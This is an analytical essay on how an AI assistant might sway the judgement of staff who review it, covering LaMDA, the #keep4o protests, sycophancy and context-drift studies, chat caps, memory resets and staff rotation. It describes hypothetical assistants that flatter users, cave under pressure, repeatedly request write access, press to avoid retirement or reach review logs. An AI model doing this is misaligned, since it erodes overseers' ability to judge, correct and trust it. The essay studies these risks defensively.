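Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's responsible AI group, began testing the company's chatbot LaMDA for hateful or discriminatory language in autumn 2021. He came to believe that it was sentient, with feelings and experiences of its own. Managers at Google examined his evidence and rejected it. He invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, spoke to the staff of a congressional committee and, in June 2022, told his story to the *Washington Post*. Google put him on paid leave for breaking confidentiality rules. Before he lost access to his account, he wrote to about 200 colleagues asking them to take good care of LaMDA in his absence. Google dismissed him in July.

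Lemoine's job was to check the system, and he knew broadly how it worked, but he still risked his career for it. His message to colleagues sounds like the caregiving that De Freitas describes. So technical knowledge doesn't rule out such a reaction.

But Lemoine's is one case, and it became famous because it was unusual. Google's spokesman said hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and the company knew of nobody else making claims like his. Lemoine said his conclusion rested on his religious beliefs, so he may have been open to it before he started talking to LaMDA. We can't tell whether his attachment to LaMDA led to his belief that it was sentient or followed from it.

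The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that contact can slightly shift people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious. After four weeks, people who had used a warm model rated AI systems as 4.9 points more likely to be truly conscious (on a scale of 0 to 100) than people who had used a cold one. A single session had no detectable effect. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious.

LaMDA's words are weak evidence that it wanted Lemoine's help. Lemoine published a conversation that he had edited together from several sessions. In it, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. A model trained to continue human conversations will often accept a premise like that. It would probably have written that it feared being switched off whether or not it had any goal.

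The second case involved far more people. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the standard model in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily restored the old model for paying users, then announced in early 2026 that it would withdraw access that February. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described losing "a friend of my heart" and crying all morning. Users of companion apps have reported similar distress when an update changed a chatbot's character.

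However, only a minority of the protest was openly about affection. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), 402 of 1,482 posts (27%) expressed an emotional bond. Other users complained that they had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around it. An engineer could object to losing her assistant for the same practical reason without being attached to it. A person can also have both motives, and 93 of the posts expressed both.

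Some users organised. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted more than 57,000 posts from the movement by theme, and 6,262 of them (11%) concerned collective action. A few committed people could have written many of the posts. The posts also came from people who had already joined the argument, so they can't be used to estimate the share of ChatGPT's users who cared.

The campaign shows that users can get a company to postpone a model's retirement, and that attachment was one of their reasons. One researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* considers this a safety problem in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal.

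Users could protest a model's retirement even if the model had no wish to survive. If a company trains a model on users' ratings and users rate warm replies highly, the model becomes warmer, some users become attached, and they protest when it disappears. To show that the model intended this, researchers would need evidence from its own behaviour, not just posts by upset users. For example, they could test whether it urged users to campaign without being asked, and whether it did so more often after learning of its planned retirement.

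GPT-4o's users had to campaign in public because the decision to retire the model wasn't theirs. Staff who advise on when to retire a model can influence that decision directly. An employee who felt as those users did could recommend keeping the model for another three months and give technical reasons she sincerely believed, and nobody would have reason to ask whether she was attached to it.

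## Limits on the length and frequency of conversations

A company that worries about the engineer's judgement could limit how long or how often she talks to the assistant. Persuasion, habit and attachment are reasons to consider this because of their effect on her. Another reason is that the assistant's behaviour can change as a conversation gets longer.

### How a model changes during a conversation

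The engineer's messages change the model's context but not its training. The context holds the developer's instructions and as much of the conversation as fits, so the fortieth reply can depend on all 39 earlier turns, including the model's own mistakes and concessions.

Suppose the instructions are 500 words long and each turn adds 300 words. The instructions make up over 60% of the context after one turn but less than 3% after sixty. They may still strongly influence the model's replies, since developers train models to follow them, but far more text can now also influence those replies. If the engineer called a warning harmless in turn 3 and the model agreed, the model bases every later reply on a context that includes that agreement.

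In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, and asked the question again to see whether its answer had changed. In some tests, two models spent ten rounds discussing a moral dilemma or a request that one of them would answer and the other would refuse. GPT-5 changed its answer in 54.7% of cases after a debate, and in 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with facts. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its answer in 24.9% and 27.2% of cases, respectively.

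In other tests, six models read political texts of up to 80,000 words without anyone arguing with them. Afterwards, they changed between 6.7% and 27.2% of their answers to survey questions, generally towards the politics of the text. Hiding the sentences most relevant to a question made no consistent difference, so the overall slant of the text may matter more than particular facts. A model that summarises long logs for a safety reviewer could be influenced in the same way.

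Geng and colleagues also varied the number of rounds from two to ten. The models' stated answers changed mostly in the early rounds, much as human opinions do. But their actions, such as which tool they chose for a task, kept changing as the conversation went on. An engineer who checks for drift by asking the assistant for its opinion might miss a change in its actions.

These percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work. The two models already disagreed on the safety requests, and the persuader was another model, not a person. Some of the changes may also be random variation, because a model can answer the same question differently at different times.

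In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had participants debate a controversial topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was told to oppose them. Participants' opinions moved by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.75 in a control group that read a statement instead. That difference may be due to chance. The model's position moved by 1.2 points, usually towards the participant's. So an engineer who spends ten minutes arguing that a release is safe may persuade the assistant to agree, then mistake its agreement for an independent opinion.

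### Giving way under pressure

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in longer arguments. Another model played a user who firmly held a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, and raised a new argument in every turn. The conversation ended after 25 turns, or earlier if the tested model asserted the falsehood as a general truth. They tested each model on 100 false beliefs.

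| Model | Gave way within 5 turns | Gave way within 25 turns | Gave way in turns 6–10, out of those remaining | Gave way in turns 21–25, out of those remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 42 of 49 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 26 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 20 of 58 | 2 of 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20 of 75 | 7 of 42 |

(The last two columns follow from the reported rates. Between 2 and 8 failures per model were cases where it didn't give the right answer even in the first turn. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have favoured it.)

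The totals could only rise, because a model that had given way stayed in the count, but the last two columns show that the risk of giving way was lower at the end than in turns 6 to 10. Models may not have become firmer, since the beliefs they were worst at resisting dropped out first. Still, these results don't suggest that length by itself makes a model more likely to give way late in a conversation. Long arguments seem risky mainly because they give the user more attempts.

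The model's position weakened in 44% of the turns in which the simulated user appealed to emotion, compared with 20% of those in which it used a faulty logical argument. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so this is only a correlation, but an engineer upset about a deadline may unintentionally apply the more effective kind of pressure.

Where a model's written reasoning was available, Tang and colleagues also checked whether it still contained the right answer when the model gave in. It did in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. A staff member who reads the reasoning as well as the reply could therefore catch some of these concessions.

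Real users are rarely as persistent as the simulated user. When that user followed a fixed script instead of tailoring its arguments, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave way within five turns in 20% of cases, down from 50%. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, also reported much lower rates of sycophantic replies, at 7.0% in conversations of several turns and 2.5% in single exchanges. One of the five models stayed below 1% in both, so choosing a different model might reduce sycophancy more than shortening the conversation.

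Some models may become more agreeable even without pressure. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models two weeks of real conversation history from 38 users and found that agreement tended to increase. With some models, it increased even when the added text was artificial and unrelated to the user.

OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), writing that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claimed over 95% reliability in a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then reported that safe responses in long conversations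 about suicide and self-harm had improved by a further 50%, but gave no starting rate.

The developer ran these tests on its own product, and they concern people in crisis, not engineers at work. Still, they suggest that training can reduce the problem. If so, a limit that suits this year's model may be unnecessary for the next.

### The Bing cap and break reminders

Microsoft's experience with Bing shows how quickly such a limit can become outdated. After the company added chat to the search engine in February 2023, some early users received rude or rambling replies in long sessions. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could confuse the model, and announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day. Users had to clear the context before starting a new session.

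Users complained, and Microsoft soon began to relax the cap. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported an increase to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. Microsoft also added a turn counter so people could see when a session was about to end. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again*, the limits rose to 10 turns per session and 120 per day on 8 March. Telangana Today's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's turn limit to 30 chats per session* (2023) reported that they were 30 and 300 by early June.

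Microsoft raised the limits on Bing Chat partly because a technical fix was improving its replies. The model had sometimes mixed up its own answers, the user's questions and the search results, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, so Microsoft added labels that recorded who had written what.

Microsoft wanted to improve the model's replies, not to protect users' judgement, so the episode doesn't show whether a cap protects judgement. Most users would probably not notice a cap, since Microsoft's data suggested that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The engineer would notice one, because the sixty-turn sessions would be in that 1%.

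Consumer products now mostly use reminders instead of caps. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, but OpenAI gives no figures on whether people take one or whether it helps. In late 2025, the companion app Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day. It then removed that kind of chat for them but kept other features, such as tools for making stories and videos.

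Some US states require companion systems to give users reminders during long conversations. Under California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, an operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours of continuing conversation to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users of any age, at the same interval, that they aren't talking to a person.

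A similar rule at work would do little for the engineer. She uses the assistant for two hours a day, so she would never see a three-hour reminder, and she already knows it is an AI system. Even for people who don't know this, the reminder may not reduce persuasion much, since the conspiracy experiment described earlier found no significant difference in persuasion between a model presented as an AI tool and one presented as a human expert.

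### What different limits interrupt

A cap on turns mainly protects the model. It keeps the context short and ends an argument before the user has made many attempts to change the model's answer. In Tang and colleagues' test, stopping after 5 turns instead of 25 would have avoided 32 to 46 failures per 100 false beliefs, depending on the model. The cap would protect the engineer less, because a single message can have most of the effect of a full conversation.

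A cap on daily minutes could reduce tiredness, habit and the time available for personal talk. The MIT and OpenAI trial can't show whether a cap would make people less dependent on a chatbot, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot. The evidence on tiredness is somewhat better, since the testers of Claude Code refused a dangerous command less often after many earlier requests. That result supports limiting how many requests a person has to approve in one sitting, which is different from limiting minutes.

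Shortening each day's session may also reduce the assistant's persuasive effect less than having staff use it on fewer days. If most of the effect comes in the first few turns on a subject, cutting a session from two hours to one will hardly reduce it. In the earlier worked example, weekly sessions had a much smaller total effect than daily ones, though this advantage depends on people forgetting steadily between sessions. If the company wants to limit exposure, it should at least consider days without the assistant before it shortens every session.

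A compulsory break before a decision might make the engineer wait a night, or a week, between her last conversation about a release and her approval of it. This gives any persuasive effect time to fade, but very little faded overnight in the worked example, and the conspiracy beliefs hadn't moved back toward their earlier levels even after two months.

The break is probably more useful as time to check what the assistant told her, and she can't do that properly if she spends the break asking the same assistant. None of the experiments described so far tested such a break. A simple trial could give all participants the same persuasive conversation about a planted flaw and randomise whether they decide immediately, the next day without access to other sources, or the next day with access. Comparing the two delayed groups would show how much of any benefit came from checking.

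Starting a fresh conversation for each task removes earlier arguments and concessions from the model's context, unless stored memory brings them back. This limit has the most direct support of the four, because Geng et al. and Jain and Park both compared models with and without accumulated text. However, it affects only the system. Staff still remember their earlier conversations and like the assistant as much as before.

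Starting a new conversation also has drawbacks. The engineer has to explain the project again and may leave out something important. Risks can also be harder to spot, because a request that seems harmless by itself may look worrying next to something the user wrote last week. For this reason, OpenAI now has a model write short notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. A company that clears the context between tasks might want to keep a similar record of refused requests and unresolved warnings.

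The engineer can also use new conversations as a check. Suppose after three hours the assistant agrees that a failing test doesn't matter. Before she acts on this, she could describe the failure neutrally in several new conversations and ask whether it matters. If most of the new answers differ from the old one, something in the long conversation probably caused the difference. It may have been a relevant fact, so she can add it to the new conversations and see whether the answers change. If they don't, the assistant may have given in to her.

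### Whether limits are worth the trouble

Opinions can shift measurably within ten minutes, so no cap that staff would tolerate can prevent persuasion on a single question. A cap might still reduce the number of questions the engineer settles with the assistant in a day. But this would help only if she asked a colleague or ran a test to answer the remaining questions. If she guessed instead, her judgement might get worse.

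People can also start a new conversation after reaching the limit. Bing's original limits allowed ten full sessions a day. Clearing the context removed whatever had confused the model, but a determined user could try again.

Tang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra gave way to 25% of false beliefs within five turns. If each new conversation had an independent 25% chance of success, a user who held five conversations of five turns each would persuade the model at least once 76% of the time, compared with 65% in a single conversation of 25 turns. The true figure for the short conversations is probably lower, because a model that resists a particular belief once is likely to resist it again. Still, an engineer who keeps opening new sessions until the model agrees with her could defeat the purpose of the cap.

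A more serious objection is that limits would disrupt useful work. Staff may depend on an assistant for much of the working week, and some systems now work by themselves for much longer than any conversation. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes models whose tasks can last for hours, days or even weeks, and reports that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs until it trained them to do better. Such a task may involve very little contact with staff. An engineer might write one instruction on Monday and read one report on Thursday. Limiting the running time would stop the work without much reducing her contact with the system.

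A narrower option is for the company to limit only conversations that have no task, such as those about the engineer's family or the assistant's feelings. She could still use the assistant for as long as a bug requires. This targets the kind of emotional conversation that increased reliance in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and the company would lose little work.

To enforce such a limit, though, the company would have to distinguish personal talk from work, which could mean monitoring private conversations. It could avoid some of this by providing the assistant only inside work tools, without a general chat window. Staff could still type personal messages into a coding tool, but they would have less reason to. Some would use a consumer chatbot at home instead, which might be better for the company if that chatbot is a different system from the one they review.

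The narrower limit would not cover judgements made during the work itself. An engineer four hours into a bug may ask the assistant whether a warning matters, and the answer is part of the task. The limit also would not stop her from checking less as the assistant's record improves. The company could cover at least the most important of these judgements by adding a rule that nobody settles a question about the assistant's own access, testing or release in a working session with it. If the assistant asked for write access to the customer database halfway through a job, the engineer could carry on with everything else but would have to take that request to someone who hadn't spent the afternoon working with the assistant.

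## Stored memory and what erasing it achieves

A new conversation clears the assistant's context, but stored memory can restore part of it. After an engineer's session on Tuesday, a program might save three notes: that her project uses a certain database, that she likes short answers, and that she thinks the access warnings are mostly false alarms. On Wednesday the program adds these notes to the context before her first message. The model hasn't changed since Tuesday, but with the notes in its context it can write as if it knew her.

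Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a test of how models use such notes, write this as

p = [M ∥ q],

where M is the set of saved notes, q is the person's new question and p is the text the model receives. The sign ∥ means that the software joins the two pieces of text. ChatGPT can save notes after each turn, and Claude at the end of a session. Many systems simply add all the notes to every new conversation. Others search a larger store, or the past conversations themselves, and add only what seems relevant.

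An assistant at work can also carry on from earlier sessions without any memory feature. If it wrote a comment in the code in March saying that a certain warning is harmless, it reads that comment again when it opens the file in June, as does any colleague or other AI system that opens the file. Design documents, task logs and the engineer's file of standing instructions have the same effect. A company that deletes the saved notes but leaves these has erased only part of the assistant's memory.

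Retraining on past conversations changes the model itself. The new version may persuade people better in general, even though it holds no notes about the engineer. Hackenburg and colleagues produced this effect on purpose by training a model on 56,283 conversations to select the most persuasive replies, which gave openly available models the 2.3-point gain described earlier. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.3 points, which may be due to chance. Deleting the notes about the engineer wouldn't undo either kind of training.

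### What memory could add to influence

If the notes record that the engineer worries about writes that can't be undone, the assistant can start with backups instead of using a turn to ask. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much more persuasive a model becomes when it knows such things in advance. One method put the participant's first rating and written reasons into the model's prompt. Another trained models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine other facts, such as age and party. They also gave all of this information to the model that selected replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (margin of error 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Prompting the model to supply facts added 2.3 points, over five times as much.

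Months of notes could include a record of which arguments had already worked on the same person, which these models didn't have. A note that the engineer gave way twice when the assistant mentioned a deadline may be a better guide than her age to what will persuade her. But personalisation can also make people less willing to take advice, as it did at first in Akbulut and colleagues' trial.

Memory also lets an assistant return to an unfinished argument. Suppose the engineer refuses it write access on Thursday because nobody has tested the backups. The following Tuesday, while she is working on something else, it mentions that the backup test has passed. The news is useful if true, but mentioning it is also a second attempt to persuade her on a question she had closed.

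There seem to be no experiments on resumed arguments, but interviews with users of companion systems suggest that people care a lot about timing. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports interviews with eight users about memory. One liked it when her companion asked whether her last batch of jasmine had dried. She was singing happily at karaoke when it asked if she was okay, because she had been in a low mood two days before. Another user had opened a new conversation to leave a personal problem behind and didn't want it to come up in the new task.

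People may also trust a system more when it seems to know them. One of Guo and colleagues' interviewees said that being remembered made the companion feel like a real person. Participants in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) said that a chatbot's memory between sessions affected their comfort, honesty and how close they felt to it.

Kirk and colleagues randomised memory in their four-week trial, however, and it made little difference. For 999 people, a program summarised each conversation and added the summaries to the model's instructions from the second day on. The summaries covered facts about the person, their preferences and emotions, and the advice the model had given. For the other 997, the model started afresh every time. People did notice the memory, and when asked whether the AI seemed to remember their conversations, those with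 it gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those without it.

Memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, but it moved their view of the model 3.0 points from "tool" towards "friend" and made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious to them. The model's warmth had a much larger effect on the tool-to-friend rating, at 14.5 points. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm model rated its memory 13.2 points higher than those with a cold one, so people can apparently mistake a friendly manner for memory.

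### Agreement with a recorded opinion

The evidence that memory changes the model's own answers is much stronger. Jain and Park used a program to condense each participant's two weeks of conversation, about 90 questions on average, into a short profile. They asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts adapted from an online forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong.

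| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the full conversations | Change with the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

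In three models, a short profile increased agreement far more than the conversations it came from. The profile contained no new information, so something else must explain the difference. Jain and Park suspect the cause was an instruction in the same prompt that told the model to personalise its reply. If they're right, a company could keep the profile, drop the instruction and avoid much of the extra agreement. Testing this would require giving models the same profile with and without the instruction.

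The study has other limits. It used a simple home-made profile, because researchers can't test the memory features of commercial chatbots through the usual programming interface. An AI model judged the replies, and in a sample of 300 it matched the majority of three human judges about 82% of the time.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested cases closer to the engineer's work. Each of the 200 cases paired a set of notes, including an opinion or personal trait, with a neutral question that called for an objective answer. The largest category, with 81 cases, was professional beliefs. The median failure rate across 18 models was 97%. But the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and kept those that also caused failures in models outside the search, so the 97% doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. It does show that most of the models were vulnerable, including some from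 the leading companies. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, and newer models may do better.

This kind of agreement is hard for the engineer to spot. Suppose that on Wednesday she asks, in deliberately neutral words, whether a new access warning matters. The note about false alarms is already in the context, and the model replies that the warning is probably harmless. She hasn't given her opinion in this conversation, so she assumes the reply is independent of it. Opening several new conversations as a check, as suggested earlier, wouldn't help if the software adds the same note to all of them. She would have to turn the memory off first.

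### Whether anyone has tested memory and persuasion together

Kirk and colleagues came close to testing whether memory makes a system more persuasive over many sessions. Half their participants talked with a model that argued for UK policies, and rated their support for each policy before and after the conversation. The main results cover liking, attachment, health and beliefs about AI, but not whether memory changed support for the policies. None of the other trials discussed so far both randomised memory across sessions and measured persuasion.

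Even that comparison could miss an effect. Participants chose from a list of 25 topics each time, so a model arguing about housing might have had notes from a conversation about trains. A better test would have people return to the same claim for several weeks. In one group, the model would have notes on each person's own objections. In a second group it would have notes on somebody else's, and in a third it would have none. If views shifted more in the first group than in the second, the gain would come from information about the person, not from having more text in the context.

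### A reset every Friday

Suppose the company deletes the assistant's conversations and saved notes at six o'clock every Friday. On Monday, the model has no record that the engineer likes short answers, thinks the access warnings are false alarms or refused it write access. It can't tailor an argument to her past objections or agree with an opinion that is no longer in its context. This is a benefit if the model is one that becomes more agreeable when it has a user's profile.

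The engineer keeps her own memories and her fondness for the assistant when its stored memory is erased, just as she does when she starts a new conversation. On Monday she still believes the explanation it gave her on Wednesday, and she still skips reviewing changes that pass the tests because she remembers how often it was right. When she gets stuck, she opens it out of habit.

Her changed beliefs may fade, but that wouldn't require a reset. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points at a later follow-up, without anyone having to delete the conversation from the AI's side. Only about a seventh of the effect remained, a much smaller share than in the studies of retention described earlier.

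In Kirk and colleagues' trial, some people used a model with no memory, which was in effect an assistant reset after every conversation, five times as often as the one in this example. They became nearly as attached as the people whose model had a memory. Their conversations were short and they shared no project with the model, so memory might matter more in a job. Still, this trial is the nearest thing to an experiment on erasure, and it gives little reason to expect that a weekly reset would make the engineer less attached.

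She can also undo the reset without meaning to. On Monday she might paste in a paragraph about the project that ends, "Ignore the access warnings, we've established that they're harmless." Friday's notes described that claim as her opinion, but the model now receives it as an established fact.

Erasure can even create a new problem. An assistant with no record of an engineer's refusal to grant it write access may ask again the next week, and the week after. By the fifth request the engineer may be tired of saying no, though nothing in the model's context shows that it has asked before. The refusal therefore has to be enforced somewhere a reset doesn't reach, such as in the software that grants access.

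### Distress when a system changes

In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed erotic role play from the app. Kitco's *UPDATE 1-What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a user named Butterworth who had spent three years with a companion called Lily Rose and "married" her in the app. In early February, she began to rebuff him. A case study summarised in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* reports that users treated the change as their companion's death and felt grief and betrayal.

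The same paper reports that when another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to bring their companion back on a different service. They could try this because they remembered the character well enough to describe it to a new model, much as the engineer can describe her project on Monday.

These cases are weak evidence about a weekly reset. Replika's update permanently changed how the chatbot behaved, without the users' agreement. Deleting an assistant's notes leaves its manner mostly unchanged, because its manner comes from its training and the developer's instructions. The engineer also has less at stake than someone who has lost a partner of three years.

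Staff might still object. One of the posts about GPT-4o came from a user who had "lost Solace" and was "stuck on a teams account" without the old model. That was presumably an employer's account, so people may form such bonds with systems they use at work. How the company introduces the change probably matters too. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* found that users also commented on the notice period, the pace of the retirement and whether the replacement was ready. Resets should upset staff less if they know about them from their first day, and so have no long shared history to lose, than if the company introduces them after a year.

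### What to erase and what to keep

Full erasure has the same drawbacks as starting a new conversation every Monday. If the engineer needs 20 minutes to explain her project, she loses about 3% of the ten hours she spends with the assistant each week. She could lose much more time if she forgets to mention a bug from March that appears only when the clocks change. One creative professional who had worked with GPT-4o called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business", although that user had lost the whole model, not just some notes.

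Full erasure also destroys evidence. Suppose a colleague discovers in June that an explanation the assistant gave in March was false. She needs the old conversations to find out which decisions relied on it and whether the model had the correct figures in its context at the time. If the company has deleted them, she can't answer either question. She also has no record to help her distinguish manipulation by the assistant from an honest mistake.

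A company could instead keep facts about the task and remove personal ones. That would stop the engineer's family troubles from influencing advice about her code. Pulipaka and colleagues found that notes from one part of a person's life improperly affected answers about another in a median of 53% of cases, though they had again chosen cases likely to cause this.

Removing personal facts would do little about agreement, because a note such as "She thinks the access warnings are false alarms" is about work and would be kept. It would be better to separate facts about the project from people's opinions of it. The assistant could keep a note that staff traced 38 of May's 40 warnings to a clock error, with a link to the investigation, and delete the engineer's view of the warnings. Sorting notes this way takes judgement, and someone other than the engineer should do at least some of it, since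 she may no longer notice which of her beliefs are opinions. Notes are short, and the sets in PersistBench averaged ten, so a colleague could read a set in a few minutes.

Pulipaka and colleagues also included 100 cases in which a good answer depended on the notes. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on these, while GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding the harmful uses. The two abilities were only weakly related across models, so a model that makes good use of project notes won't necessarily defer to its users' opinions.

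Another approach is to keep the notes and tell the model when to use them. Guo and colleagues wrote a prompt that has the model check whether each remembered item is still valid, whether the person permits its use, and whether it adds anything to the present conversation. The model then ignores the item, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks first. Two AI judges compared 400 pairs of replies with and without the prompt and preferred those with it, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. For the GPT and Claude models, the difference may be due to chance, and no users rated the replies. The notes also stay in the context, where they can still affect the reply if the model doesn't follow the prompt. If the company must be sure that a note has no influence, it has to keep the note out of the context.

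The company can remedy the loss of evidence more reliably by saving every conversation in a log that reviewers can open and the assistant can't. The log should include the notes the assistant had when it wrote each reply. Without them, a reviewer could see that the assistant called a warning harmless but not that its notes contained the engineer's opinion.

| Option | What the model has on Monday | What a reviewer can read in June | Main cost |
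|---|---|---|---|
| Full erasure | Code and shared documents | Code and shared documents | Lost project knowledge and lost evidence |
| Keep project facts, remove opinions and personal facts | Project notes, code and shared documents | The same | Somebody has to sort the notes |
| Full erasure for the model, logs for reviewers | Code and shared documents | Every conversation and note | Repeated explanations and less privacy |

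The second and third options work well together. The model would keep the project facts but could no longer consult the engineer's past opinions. Reviewers would have the complete record, and the engineer would lose little time.

Keeping the log away from the model takes some care. An assistant with broad access to the company's files might find the log, so its account should not have permission to open it or to change its permissions. A reviewer who asks the same assistant to summarise the log puts the old conversations back into its context. A developer who trains the model on the log also reintroduces them, in a form that nobody can delete later.

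The log would also contain whatever the engineer told the assistant about her family. She might reasonably object to colleagues reading it, and staff who expect their logs to be read may move personal conversations elsewhere or stop admitting their doubts. The company could limit this by letting reviewers open a log only when investigating a particular decision. It would then have to keep each log for as long as the decision stands. If a conversation in March helped to justify wider access for the assistant and the company deleted the record in May, the assistant would still have that access, but reviewers could no longer check the reasons for it.

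## Rotating staff and having decisions checked by others

A company can give the engineer's job to someone else, though it can't delete what she remembers of the assistant. If she moves to another project after six months, her contact with the assistant ends, unless the new project uses it too. The colleague who takes over starts without her fondness for it or her habit of not reviewing changes that pass the tests. He also doesn't owe it any favours, whereas she may be inclined to give it the benefit of the doubt in June if it rescued her release in March.

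In the earlier example of a half-point push every day, one person staying six months would peak at about 17 points, while six people staying a month each would each peak at about 10. Rotation would keep the opinion of whoever held the job less distorted, but it would expose six people to the contact instead of one.

Having six people instead of one matters if any of them can approve a request alone. If each person has a 1 in 10 chance of wrongly giving the assistant write access, and these chances are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the six will do so. Shorter postings should make each person less likely to agree, but the risk per person would have to fall a lot to offset the five extra people.

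### Experiments on bribery

In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of officials in posts prone to corruption. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea with a game for pairs of players, mostly students, at the University of Bonn. One player acted as a firm and the other as an official, though the instructions never mentioned bribery. The firm could offer up to 9 talers, a play currency later exchanged for cash. If the official accepted, she received three times the amount. She then chose between an honest decision, which gave each of them 36 talers, and a biased one, which gave the firm 56 and her 30. A biased decision also cost every other player in the session 3 talers.

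If a firm pays an official a bribe of 6 talers and she returns the favour, both players end up with 48 talers after a small fee, compared with 36 if there is no bribe. But she would get 54 by keeping the money and deciding honestly, so she has a selfish reason to return the favour only if the same firm might pay her again.

In a bribery game, bribes were smaller and officials made the biased decision less often when players were rematched every round than when pairs stayed together for 30 rounds. The average bribe was 1.65 talers instead of 2.93, and officials made the biased decision in 14.3% of rounds instead of 43.3%. The published article, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), reaches the same conclusion. However, the data on fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment, so players weren't randomly assigned to the two conditions. The game also left out the cost of training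 replacements.

Later experiments had mostly similar results. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned favours less often to strangers. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation didn't reduce the share of firms offering bribes, but it did lead officials to accept fewer bribes and make fewer bad decisions.

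There is much less evidence from real workplaces. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review of rotation in customs services, relies mainly on laboratory games and economic models. It does include an example from Moldova, where the administration responsible for the policy reported that a customs office collected more revenue in one week, after 80% of its staff had moved, than in the whole previous month. Rotation was ineffective in Serbia in the 1990s because corrupt networks quickly adapted to the new border crossings.

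The comparison with AI is weak in several ways. An assistant doesn't pay bribes. The closest equivalent is useful help, which every replacement gets from the first day. A firm in Abbink's game also couldn't predict how a new official would behave, whereas an AI system can be equally skilled with every replacement. It can give the tenth engineer the argument that convinced the first without remembering the first, because its ability to produce that argument comes from its training.

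The engineer's replacement may also have worked with the system before. In a company where everyone uses the same assistant, moving the engineer to another team is like moving a customs officer to a new crossing used by the same trader. To limit her exposure, the company would have to move her to a job that uses a different system or none. It could also keep her on the same team and change the model, although she might transfer her trust to the new one.

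### What compulsory rotation does to audits

Audits are a closer comparison because no bribe is involved and the same client meets each new auditor. Regulators worry that an audit partner, who leads the team checking a company's accounts, will question the company's managers less after knowing them for years. The US therefore requires a new partner after five years. The EU allows partners seven years and also requires a new audit firm after ten, although many countries permit extensions.

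Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, studied 3,333 US companies between 2008 and 2014, with 3,852 changes of partner. On most measures, audit quality neither fell during a partner's term nor improved when a new one arrived. But companies announced more corrections to their published accounts in the two years after a change. New partners may have found old mistakes, but the researchers tested many measures, so this one result could be due to chance.

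This doesn't show that long contact is harmless. Nobody in the study could lead the same audit for more than five years, and Gipper and colleagues suggest that this limit may be short enough to prevent a decline. The engineer works with the assistant for only six months, but she spends about 250 hours with it in that time, while the median partner spent 293 hours on an audit in a year.

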